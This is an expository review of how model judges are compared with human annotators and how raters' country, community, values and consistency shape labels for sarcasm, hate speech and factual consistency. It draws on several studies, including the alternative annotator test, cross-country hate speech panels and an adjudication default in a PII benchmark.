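*Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original commit-message study, found that GPT-4 correlated with the raters' average about as well as pairs of raters correlated with each other. It took this as a sign that GPT-4 and the raters performed comparably. The matched figures support that conclusion reasonably well for "why", but not for "what".

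The newer models showed the same false leads over humans on disputed samples. For "why", they scored 0.50 to 0.56, above the raters' 0.40 with each other but below the held-out human's 0.57. For content adequacy, they scored 0.25 to 0.53 while the held-out human was near zero. The human in the judge's place had done much the same. These results don't prove that the newer models are worse judges than the older ones, because the prompts were chosen for the older models.

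One system, CodeVisionary, did beat the held-out human. It has several model agents negotiate a score, and it reached 0.52 on readability using the small model GPT-5.4-mini. Its lead across all samples was significant when it and the held-out human were compared with the same eight raters. This may show only that a group of agents scores closer to the middle than one student does, since an average of several opinions tends to be steadier than a single one.

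For researchers who need a single score, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), which gives disputed samples less weight:

HCA = Σ w<sub>i</sub>(R<sub>i</sub> − J<sub>i</sub>) / Σ w<sub>i</sub>(R<sub>i</sub> − H<sub>i</sub>)

For sample *i*, J is the judge's average distance from the individual human ratings, H is the humans' average distance from each other, and R is the expected distance for a random scorer. The weight w is R − H, or zero if that is negative. A random scorer gets about 0, and the human reference is 1.

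In the paper's example, all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, and three people rate one sample 5, 5, 5, another 4, 4, 3 and a third 1, 3, 5. The samples get weights of 2, 0.67 and 0, so the third does not count. A judge that gives the first two samples a 4 has an HCA of 0.60. GPT-4 had an HCA of 0.75 for "what" and 0.87 for "why". All three newer models had an HCA below zero on the conciseness of Java summaries, which means their ratings were further from the human ratings than random ratings would have been.

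### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also leave out one human at a time, but their aim is a yes-or-no decision about whether a model can replace human annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen samples. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each sample, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out annotator. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the remaining ratings instead.
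2. Find ρ<sub>model</sub>, the proportion of samples on which the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the left-out person does. Then find ρ<sub>human</sub>, the proportion on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a *t*-test to check whether ρ<sub>model</sub> is significantly greater than ρ<sub>human</sub> − ε. The margin ε allows for the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
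4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of annotators against whom the model passes. If it is at least 0.5, the model can replace a human annotator.

A model can "win" against an annotator who does slightly better. Suppose the left-out annotator matches the others better on 20 of 100 samples, the model does on 15, and they tie on 65. Then ρ<sub>human</sub> is 0.85 and ρ<sub>model</sub> is 0.80. The model wins with a margin of 0.2 (*p* < 0.01) but not with a margin of 0.1.

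Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With simple prompts, none passed on MT-Bench or on the expert ratings in SummEval, but at least one passed on each of the other eight. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval.

Both methods compare the judge with a held-out human, but they can lead to different conclusions. He et al. test whether the gap between the two differs from zero, whereas the alternative annotator test allows the judge to fall slightly short. GPT-4 was only 0.03 behind the held-out human on "why", so it could well pass the alternative annotator test.

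The alternative annotator test and alpha can also give different results when most samples have the same label. In SummEval, 89% of the majority scores for consistency are 5. A judge that always answered 5 would pass the test because it would tie on nearly every sample, but its alpha would be about zero. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

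The test also produces one result for the whole dataset, so a judge could pass while doing badly on a small group of samples that He and colleagues would examine separately. Running it only on disputed samples would bring back the selection effect. In the example with three people who are each right 80% of the time, the equally good judge would match the remaining two people at least as well as the left-out person does on all of the texts where the three split. The left-out person would match them at least as well as the judge does on only 77% of those texts. With enough texts, the judge would beat every annotator even with the margin set to zero.

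The original test also requires a record of who gave each label, which the published code-summary ratings lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per sample, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after the replacement. By default, the model passes if there is 95% confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. With a standard step-by-step prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with each model's best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even a random labeller may pass when agreement is very low.

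### Which label is correct

All these methods measure how close a judge is to a group of people. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for their test always predicts the majority vote, or the mean for numerical ratings. A judge that repeats all the majority's mistakes would therefore get a perfect result. A judge that labeled the reply about Clinton correctly would lose that sample under either method.

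Closeness to the group can still be a good guide to accuracy when the group is usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on simple photographs with known answers, which people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is least likely to hold for disputed samples, because the group is divided and its majority may depend on who took part.

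The choice of annotator group can matter more than the choice of judge. When Narayanan increased the size of a model judge 64-fold, its average correlation with SummEval's experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded about 0.05. The judge would therefore look fairly good compared with a left-out expert but very poor compared with a left-out crowd worker. Neither comparison shows which group rated the summaries correctly.

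To show that a model judge is better than people at disputed samples, researchers need labels from outside the comparison. A blinded adjudicator, like the independent judge in the TREC study, can provide them. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for this purpose, which replaces the remaining annotators with the correct answers and sets the margin to zero. The result can depend on whether the model is compared with the average person or with each person. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. But the sentence about the Xiamen plant has no single correct answer, so an adjudicator who chose one reading would only add another vote.

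## How raters' backgrounds affect their labels

When three annotators split two to one over a text's label, replacing one of them can reverse the label. If people in one country tend to read the text differently from people in another, the label depends partly on where the researchers recruited. *Rater background* is the country, first language, community, values and training a person brings to a text. Its effects are easy to find in studies of sarcasm and offensive language, but they are usually smaller than the differences between people who share a background.

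### A sunny day at work

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, had two Indian linguists label American texts that Americans had already labelled as sarcastic or not. For the tweet "Suns out and I'm working,#yay", the American label was "sarcastic" and the linguists' was "not sarcastic".

On the American reading, good weather is a treat and the writer is stuck at work, so "#yay" must be sarcastic. The linguists weren't sure that a sunny day is pleasant, given the temperatures in India. Someone who associates sun with heat loses little by working through it, so "#yay" could be sincere. The two sides disagreed about whether the writer had anything to complain about, though both understood the words and knew what sarcasm is.

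The American reading is probably right if the label is meant to record what the writer intended, but if it is meant to record how the tweet comes across, each label may be right for its own readers. *iSarcasm* (2019) argues that labels from third parties may miss the author's intention for this kind of reason. The linguists' label isn't a label error in the sense used so far, because they would have had to learn how Americans feel about sunshine, not just reread the instructions, to withdraw it.

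Across 2,278 tweets, the linguists had a kappa of 0.69 with each other but only 0.52 and 0.51 with the American labels. It is tempting to put this gap down to irony that the linguists missed, but the published percentages convert to these counts:

| | Sarcastic only to the Americans | Sarcastic only to the linguist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First linguist | 77 | 395 |
| Second linguist | 105 | 350 |

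In most conflicts, unlike the one over the "#yay" tweet, the linguists saw sarcasm where the Americans saw none. Joshi and colleagues report that the linguists grew suspicious of every sentence they labeled, such as "I have the worlds best neighbors!" Anyone who spends hours looking for sarcasm might do the same, wherever they come from.

The two linguists also differed from each other. On a second set of 5,854 forum posts, one had a kappa of 0.57 with the American labels and the other 0.29. Both linguists were over 50 and had spent more than 8,000 hours labelling English text, while crowd workers produced the American labels for the forum posts. With only two linguists, Joshi and colleagues can't separate the effect of country from the effects of age, training and personal habit.

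### How background can change a label

Some differences come from **vocabulary and idiom**. The linguists looked up slang in an online dictionary, and after meeting a word a few times they went back to check their earlier labels. But a dictionary doesn't help readers who don't realise they have missed something. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English comments from social media, with the option to answer "I do not understand this message". *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same dataset, reports that people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose that answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. These raters seem unlikely to have understood English comments less well than people in, say, Vietnam or Egypt. They may have been readier to admit confusion,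 or better at noticing a reference they didn't get.

**Local knowledge** affects how people read names, places and events. The Indian linguists couldn't tell whether a tweet praising West Ham's forwards was sincere, because they didn't know the players. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label online posts. In every country except South Africa, most raters labelled a racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, as hate speech.

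People who know more about a place don't necessarily find more hate speech in posts about it. Most Australian and British raters labelled a complaint about Malays as hate speech, but most raters in Singapore, where Malays are a minority, did not. The local raters may have known something that made the remark milder, or they may have shared the prejudice. With five raters per country, one changed vote might also have reversed a country's label.

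Recognizing irony depends partly on that knowledge. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which the countries' majority labels differed and judged sarcasm the most common reason. But two of the researchers inferred the reasons from the posts, and the raters might have explained their labels differently.

**Norms of offence and politeness** can change a label even when everyone understands a text the same way. Joshi and colleagues cite the linguist Deborah Tannen's example of a guest thanking the host for a meal, which sounds polite in some cultures and sarcastic in others. The force of a swear word also varies between cultures.

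People may also differ in how strictly they read an instruction. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language, which included "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language", and let the other half use their own. They measured regional differences with the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. F was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, so the definition seems to have narrowed the differences a little, but raters still had to decide what counted as strongly impolite. The experiment can't show whether the remaining differences came from how raters read the definition, how they used the rating scale or what offended them.

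### Differences between countries

Lee and colleagues' study shows most clearly how much a yes-or-no label depends on the choice of country. They collected 1,580 posts, of which 980 came from an existing, mostly American dataset and 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each of the five countries read the same definition and examples, then labelled every post as hate speech or not. Each country's label was decided by majority vote.

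The panels from all five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Five panels from the same country would also disagree on some posts. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five labels from the 25 on each post, ignoring country.

| Panels compared | Posts with the same label |
| --- | --- |
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
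| Two random panels | about 81% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

Raters from two different countries disagreed on 21.2% of posts on average, while two random panels disagreed on about 19%. Grouping raters by country therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average, although it added seven for Singapore and South Africa. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but most of the disagreement between countries would also have occurred between random panels.

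This comparison probably understates the effect of country, because the random panels mixed people from all five countries. Two separate panels from the same country would presumably agree more often than two mixed ones. But some of the apparent effect of country may come from recruitment. The two pairs that agreed least both included Singapore, whose raters were the only ones from a platform called Tictag. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that different platforms attract different people.

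Labels from pairs of countries also agreed more often on the mostly American posts (80.5%) than on posts from the other four countries (76.2%), as one would expect if local knowledge affects how people label.

Annotators' country also affects how often a model judge conflicts with them. A 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels but 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. An adjudicator would receive about 19% of the posts as conflicts if the original labels were American and about 25% if they were Singaporean. Telling GPT-4 which country to judge for didn't help. When asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, it matched slightly fewer Singaporean labels than before.

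Davani and colleagues covered more countries, which they grouped into eight regions, and used a five-point scale starting at 0. Average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status.

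With so many ratings, however, even small differences are statistically significant. The largest gap between regions, 0.39 points, was less than a third of the standard deviation of the ratings within a region. Davani and colleagues also estimated that differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in scores, differences between countries 2.9%, and differences between regions 0.7%. *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018) had already found more variation between individuals than between countries in 18,125 toxicity ratings by people from 50 countries.

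Those percentages describe how harsh a person or country is overall, so they would not distinguish two countries that have the same average but object to different comments. Agreement measures can, and here they also suggest a small effect. Agreement coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people in the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in different regions. Agreement was low everywhere partly because Davani and colleagues had chosen many comments that earlier raters disagreed about.

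Group differences aren't always this small, as when raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur disagreed about contented faces. A researcher can't know in advance whether the differences on a new task will be small or large.

### Differences within a community

Country is a crude way to group people, so members of a closer community might agree more. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* using reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now also use among themselves. They recruited 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities. Each person read 100 posts containing a slur historically aimed at their own community and decided, among other things, whether each post should be reported as hate speech.

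Agreement was low in every group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 for the LGBTQIA+ raters, 0.06 for the Black raters and 0.21 for the women. This was partly because the posts often didn't reveal who was speaking. But alpha for reporting a post was still only 0.18 when raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider. In interviews, seven raters described very different personal histories with the words.

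The participants all came through networks for AI researchers, so they were probably more alike in education than their communities as a whole, but they still disagreed. One member of a community therefore can't stand in for the rest. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the study doesn't show that outsiders would do as well. Insiders could disagree with each other and still be better, on average, at recognising friendly uses. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

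Researchers can also group raters by their moral values. Davani and colleagues gave their raters a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while those who scored one point above it on purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. In the published version of the study, they conclude that moral values matter far more than geography.

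The figures in the 2023 version give that conclusion only limited support. A one-point difference on the 1-to-5 questionnaire shifts the rating by much less than the gap between the harshest and mildest regions. The estimated effect of a country's average score for care was larger, at 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the 39.5% that comes from individuals probably has little to do with these six concerns.

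Groups of raters with similar values weren't reliably more consistent either. Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters by moral scores, and agreement within a cluster ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. The most consistent cluster had higher agreement than any region, but raters in the least consistent cluster agreed with each other less than with everyone else.

### The same rater twice

Some disagreement between two people reflects how each happened to answer that day rather than a lasting difference between them. Xu and Jurgens mention that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. The figure comes from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), in which 16 crowd workers in the United States, all with English as their first language, labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks and then labelled the same texts again two weeks later.

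| Task | Two raters agreed | The same rater agreed | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the comment offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Pairs of raters disagreed on 33.3% of texts, and individual raters disagreed with their own earlier answers on 25.8%. If every rater had the same tendencies, these two figures would be about equal. The 7.5-point gap is therefore a rough measure of lasting differences between raters, and the remaining 25.8 points reflect inconsistency that any rater might show. Remembering their earlier answers could have made raters look more consistent than they were, while real changes of mind would have made them look less consistent.

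The 25% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. It also can't be compared directly with the two points that country added in the hate speech study, because that study used majority votes rather than individuals' labels. But it shows that raters with different backgrounds can disagree for reasons unrelated to those backgrounds. Few researchers check for this. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

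Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that repeated labels would separate two kinds of disagreement. Their idea was that when people disagree but each sticks to their own answer, the cause is probably a difference in perspective, and when they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult. Only 14.5% of the texts clearly fitted the first description. When two researchers independently sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, they often disagreed, and their final categories didn't predict which texts had stable labels. Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that their experiment had failed to validate the idea.

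Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert repeated the task weeks or months later and chose fairly similar boundaries, but kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the categories. The study covers one person doing an unusual task, so it shows only that such inconsistency can happen.

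### Whether demographics predict labels

If individuals differ so much, a rater's age, gender or ethnicity may do little to predict their labels. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined this in four datasets of harmful language, using models that account for both the rater and the text. Each rater has a personal baseline in the models, so that someone who finds everything offensive doesn't distort the other estimates.

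Personal baselines matter because each person labels many texts. In POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, 262 people gave about 50 ratings each. If a few older raters are unusually harsh, a model without personal baselines treats their hundreds of ratings as separate pieces of evidence about older people, even though they come from only a few individuals. The original POPQUORN paper reported demographic effects. When Maurer and colleagues included personal baselines, they found no trait with a clear effect by itself, either in POPQUORN or in a larger hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters.

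Xu and Jurgens likewise conclude from earlier research that adding demographic information to a model that predicts people's labels may bring only limited gains, and that a group's average doesn't reliably describe its members.

The first of several good replies comes from Maurer and colleagues' own results, where some rater traits mattered only in combination with features of the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings given by older people more than those given by younger people. An average over all comments hides this difference because most comments don't contain such words. But the combinations varied a lot between datasets, so Maurer and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

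Another reply is that raters' backgrounds may have effects that the study couldn't clearly detect. The method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, and 262 people is not many for comparing several age groups, ethnicities and occupations at once.

When researchers combine labels from a large panel, individual differences largely cancel out, but a tendency that the whole panel shares does not. Davani and colleagues' percentages give a rough sense of scale. The variation due to individuals (39.5%) shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, while the variation due to country and region (2.9% + 0.7% = 3.6%) stays the same if all the raters come from one country.

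| Raters from one country | Left from individuals | Left from country and region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Individual differences account for eleven times as much of the variation in a single rater's labels as differences between countries and regions. When the labels of eleven raters from one country are averaged, the two matter equally, and with a hundred raters the country matters far more. Nationality can therefore be a poor predictor of how one person will label a comment, even though recruiting everyone in one country biases the average. Hiring more people from the same place would make the average more stable without removing the bias.

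When one or two people adjudicate each conflict, their personal habits probably affect the decisions more than their nationalities do. Two adjudicators from the same country might disagree almost as often as two from different countries.

### Entailment and first language

There is little sign that lasting differences between raters are limited to judgements of offence. In the experiment with repeated labels, the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others was largest for entailment, a seemingly more objective task in which raters decide whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or does neither. The gap was 14 points for entailment and 6 for offensive language, though the ranking of tasks is uncertain with 16 people and 50 texts per task.

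Other research on entailment also suggests that annotators can disagree even when they are confident. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83% of their answers, and much of the variation came from differences between people. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people label each of 225 sentence pairs and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two. However, a person can be sure of one label today and of another in two weeks.

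This evidence doesn't show that background causes the differences. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographics don't consistently explain how people label entailment. People may differ in how much they are willing to infer from a sentence, and this may vary as much within a country as between countries.

A rater's first language could affect their labels, since a non-native reader could miss an idiom or a grammatical ambiguity. *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives* (2018) reports a small comparison in which five linguists, three native English speakers and two fluent non-native speakers, labelled the meanings of words such as "for" and "of". Pairs of linguists agreed on 72% to 79% of one type of label and 74% to 88% of another, with no obvious link to native language. All five had advanced training and worked from a detailed manual, so the result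 is weak evidence about crowd workers who interpret slang without one.

### Factual consistency

Researchers have studied how raters' backgrounds affect labels for offensive language more than labels for factual consistency, and the findings on offence may not carry over. Norms of politeness have no obvious bearing on whether an article supports its summary. Local knowledge might matter more, as in the example of the golfer's green jacket. Raters could also differ in how strictly they read "supported by the article". Both effects are plausible, but the studies of hate speech and sarcasm can't show how common they are when people label summaries.

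The best evidence on factual consistency compares raters by training rather than by country. SummEval's experts and crowd workers rated the same summaries very differently, though they also followed different procedures. But general practitioners and fact checkers showed little sign of differing from each other when they judged whether chatbots' medical answers were true.

There is much less evidence about the effect of nationality. Atasoy and colleagues chose two adjudicators from different countries, but no pair from a single country reviewed the same summaries, so the two adjudicators' agreement can't show whether nationality made any difference. Both had also seen the same labels and reasons, which could have drawn them towards the same answer and hidden a difference.

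A better test would have at least two panels in each country label the same summaries without seeing any earlier labels. If the researchers recruited and instructed every panel in the same way, and panels from different countries still agreed less often than panels from the same country, country would be a likely cause. Having the raters label some summaries again a few weeks later would show how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. Asking each rater to mark the sentence in the article that they based their label on would help explain the rest. The reason matters because a rater who lacks a piece of knowledge needs a different remedy from one who has it but thinks the instructions forbid using it.

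## Setting a final label when raters' backgrounds differ

In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, two adjudicators from different countries disagreed on 22 summaries, 5 from QAGS-C and 17 from SummEval. With only one adjudicator per country, we can't tell how many of these disagreements came from culture and how many would arise between any two people.

Atasoy and colleagues attributed some of the disagreements to different definitions of hallucination (content that the source doesn't support), but two people from the same town could easily define it differently too. A disagreement between raters from different countries can show that a text has more than one reading, which is useful when setting its label, but not that each reading is typical of a country.

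### Separating country from individual

Having several raters per country would let researchers separate the effect of country from differences between individual raters. Suppose four raters from each of two countries label the 100 SummEval summaries, which gives 12 same-country pairs and 16 mixed pairs. Suppose also that the mixed pairs disagree on 17 summaries on average, as the real adjudicators did. If the same-country pairs disagree on 16 on average, country hardly matters. If they disagree on only 5, country probably matters a lot, as long as the researchers recruited both groups in the same way.

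Four raters per country is also about the minimum for a statistical test. In a *permutation test*, researchers shuffle the country labels among the raters and check how often a random grouping produces a gap at least as large as the real one. There are 35 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, so if the real split gives the largest gap, the p-value is 1/35, or about 3%. With three raters per country there are only 10 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 10%.

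Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, reduce the comparison to one number per group:

Group Association Index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much a group's members agree with each other, and xRR measures how much they agree with outsiders. An index comparing the two equals 1 when members agree with each other and with outsiders equally. An index below 1 means they agree more with outsiders, perhaps because the group contains subgroups with different views.

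In the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected from 21 countries, the index was 1.00 for the Sinosphere, 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. The last figure is the ratio of two small numbers, 0.142 and 0.104, so knowing that two raters both came from sub-Saharan Africa would do little to predict whether they agreed.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also used the DICES-350 dataset, in which 104 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Neither men nor women showed a significant group effect. But the index was 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women, so a panel balanced by gender and race separately could still miss a difference. Only nine of the raters were White men, though theirs was the only one of these results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

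If raters in each country label different texts, a difference in labels between countries could come from the texts or the raters. In *GENDIS* (2026), annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled how YouTube comments from their own country discuss gender, with 3,200 comments per country. The researchers also caution that such small panels "cannot represent their national contexts in full".

### When the first annotator wins by default

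Recruiting a mixed panel achieves little if a default rule then discards some of the panel's labels. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) found such a rule in a benchmark of 24,939 customer-service texts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. The benchmark tests the detection of personal information, such as names and phone numbers.

Two annotators independently marked the personal information in nearly every text. They marked the same passages with the same types in 59.1% of texts. When they chose the same start and end points, they nearly always agreed on the type of information. Kulshreshtha and colleagues therefore attribute most of the disagreement to boundaries, such as whether a title is part of a name. However, their scoring can't distinguish a shifted boundary from a passage that one annotator missed.

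The design called for a third pass whenever the annotators disagreed, but about a quarter of disagreements never got one. In those cases, the benchmark kept annotator A's labels 98.7% of the time. This undocumented default set the labels for 10.6% of all texts, ranging from 4.2% in Chinese to 16.5% in Arabic. When a disagreement did get a third pass, the final labels matched B's about as often as A's, so the overall preference for A came from the default.

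Expert reviewers had relabelled a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch. Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated A's and B's labels as the outputs of two systems and scored each set against the benchmark's labels and against the reviewers' labels. Scores are F1, from 0 to 100, and a passage counts as correct only if its start, end and type all match.

| Output | Against the benchmark's labels | Against the reviewers' labels | Change |
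| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead over B | +2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

The outputs stayed the same, but A's lead disappeared. The 95% interval for the change in the lead runs from 1.97 to 3.87 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest effect was in Hindi, where A's score fell by 7.55 points and A went from 3.97 points ahead of B to 1.30 behind. The 1.30-point gap is too small to show that B was better.

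In Swedish, A's score fell by only 0.78 points. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest this is because the Swedish reviewers also tended to match A. But the interval runs from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 7.4, so the Swedish result is weak evidence of whether the score fell or rose.

A's lead disappeared largely because the benchmark had scored A against A's own labels. On 94.9% of the sampled texts, the benchmark's labels were exact copies of A's or B's, more often A's. On the 135 texts where they copied neither, A's lead was about zero, with an interval of ±4.5 points, so there are too few of these texts to show whether A would keep any advantage under a neutral rule.

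A and B were people, so model scores could move more or less than these. The record doesn't identify the annotators, so "A" may stand for many people, and their backgrounds are unknown. But if a panel had one rater from each of two countries, the same default would settle every unadjudicated conflict in favor of the rater from the country listed first.

Researchers who keep the individual labels can easily detect such a default by counting how often the final labels exactly match each annotator's. The benchmark's labels matched A's on 83.4% of the sampled texts and B's on 76.1%, while the reviewers' labels matched each annotator's on about 70.5%. For a mixed panel, researchers can make the same count for each group.

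Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing how much scores change when a second defensible set of labels replaces the first. They report a change of up to 6.3 points for this benchmark, more than twice A's original lead.

### Options for a divided panel

In an invented example, ten raters decide whether a comment is offensive.

| | Offensive | Not offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A (6 raters) | 1 | 5 |
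| Country B (4 raters) | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

A model judge answers "not offensive" and gives that answer a probability of 80%. Whether the answer counts as correct depends on how the researchers set the reference label.

| Option | Reference label | Judge's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Not offensive | Right |
| Panel matched to users, three-quarters of them in country B | Offensive | Wrong |
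| Separate labels | A: not offensive. B: offensive | Right for A, wrong for B |
| Distribution | 60% not offensive | 20 points too high |
| Indecisive label | Both defensible | Depends on the scoring rule |

A majority vote takes the least work, since researchers already have the votes. The main objection is that the result can depend on how many raters are recruited from each country. With four raters from country A and six from country B, and each group voting in the same proportions as before, "offensive" would win narrowly.

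A matched panel represents each group in proportion to its share of the intended users. Researchers can recruit in those proportions or weight the votes afterwards. Here, three-quarters of users live in country B, so the weighted share for "offensive" is

0.25 × 1/6 + 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.60

The label changes to "offensive" once country B has more than about 57% of users. Researchers therefore need to know who the users are and have enough raters from each group. Country B's raters are only four people representing three-quarters of the users, so one changed vote among them would reverse the label again.

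In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) reduce the cost of collecting votes by predicting them instead. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated 0 to 4 for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. Someone then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men. For each new comment, the system fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 randomly drawn juries and takes the median of their averages.

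On average, the predictions missed an individual's actual rating by 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. A version that used only the annotators' groups missed by 0.81, so group information helped somewhat, but individual histories helped more.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries whose share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that of the original dataset. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had also disagreed about. The juries' make-up probably doesn't account for all of these reversals, because Gordon and colleagues compared the juries with a different kind of model, not with a jury that had the dataset's original make-up.

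The main objection to any matched panel is that someone has to choose it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They suggest publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. The method also requires personal information about annotators, which could leak.

Researchers can avoid choosing between groups by giving each text a separate label for each group. They take a majority vote within each group and report the judge's accuracy for each. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is before inferring a label for each group. Annotation costs grow with the number of groups, since each group needs several raters for every text.

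A group label can also hide disagreement within the group, or suggest a difference between groups that isn't there. In the invented example, one rater in each country disagreed with the rest. If country made no difference, at least three of the four "offensive" votes would still come from country B by chance about 12% of the time. Showing that the countries differ requires ratings of many texts.

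A distribution keeps the votes but not necessarily who cast them. Researchers compare the judge's probability with the share of raters who chose each label, so a judge that gave "not offensive" 60% would score perfectly here. Gordon and colleagues object that people who must act on a label usually need to know who disagrees and why, not just how many do. The distribution also depends on who was recruited, as a majority vote does. If the two countries were weighted equally, the share for "not offensive" would be 54%.

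Estimating a distribution well takes many raters. With ten raters, an observed share of 60% is compatible with a true share of about 31% to 83%. With 100, the range is still 50% to 69%. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, when comparing two models on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than rating more items fewer times. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the same rater labeling many items. Under one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on the DICES data and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

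Even a precise distribution can't show whether the raters thought the other label was wrong. All ten might have considered both labels defensible and picked one because they had to. Researchers can record this with an indecisive label, either by adding an option such as "both defensible" and telling raters when to use it, or by asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. This can take longer because raters have to consider more than one reading.

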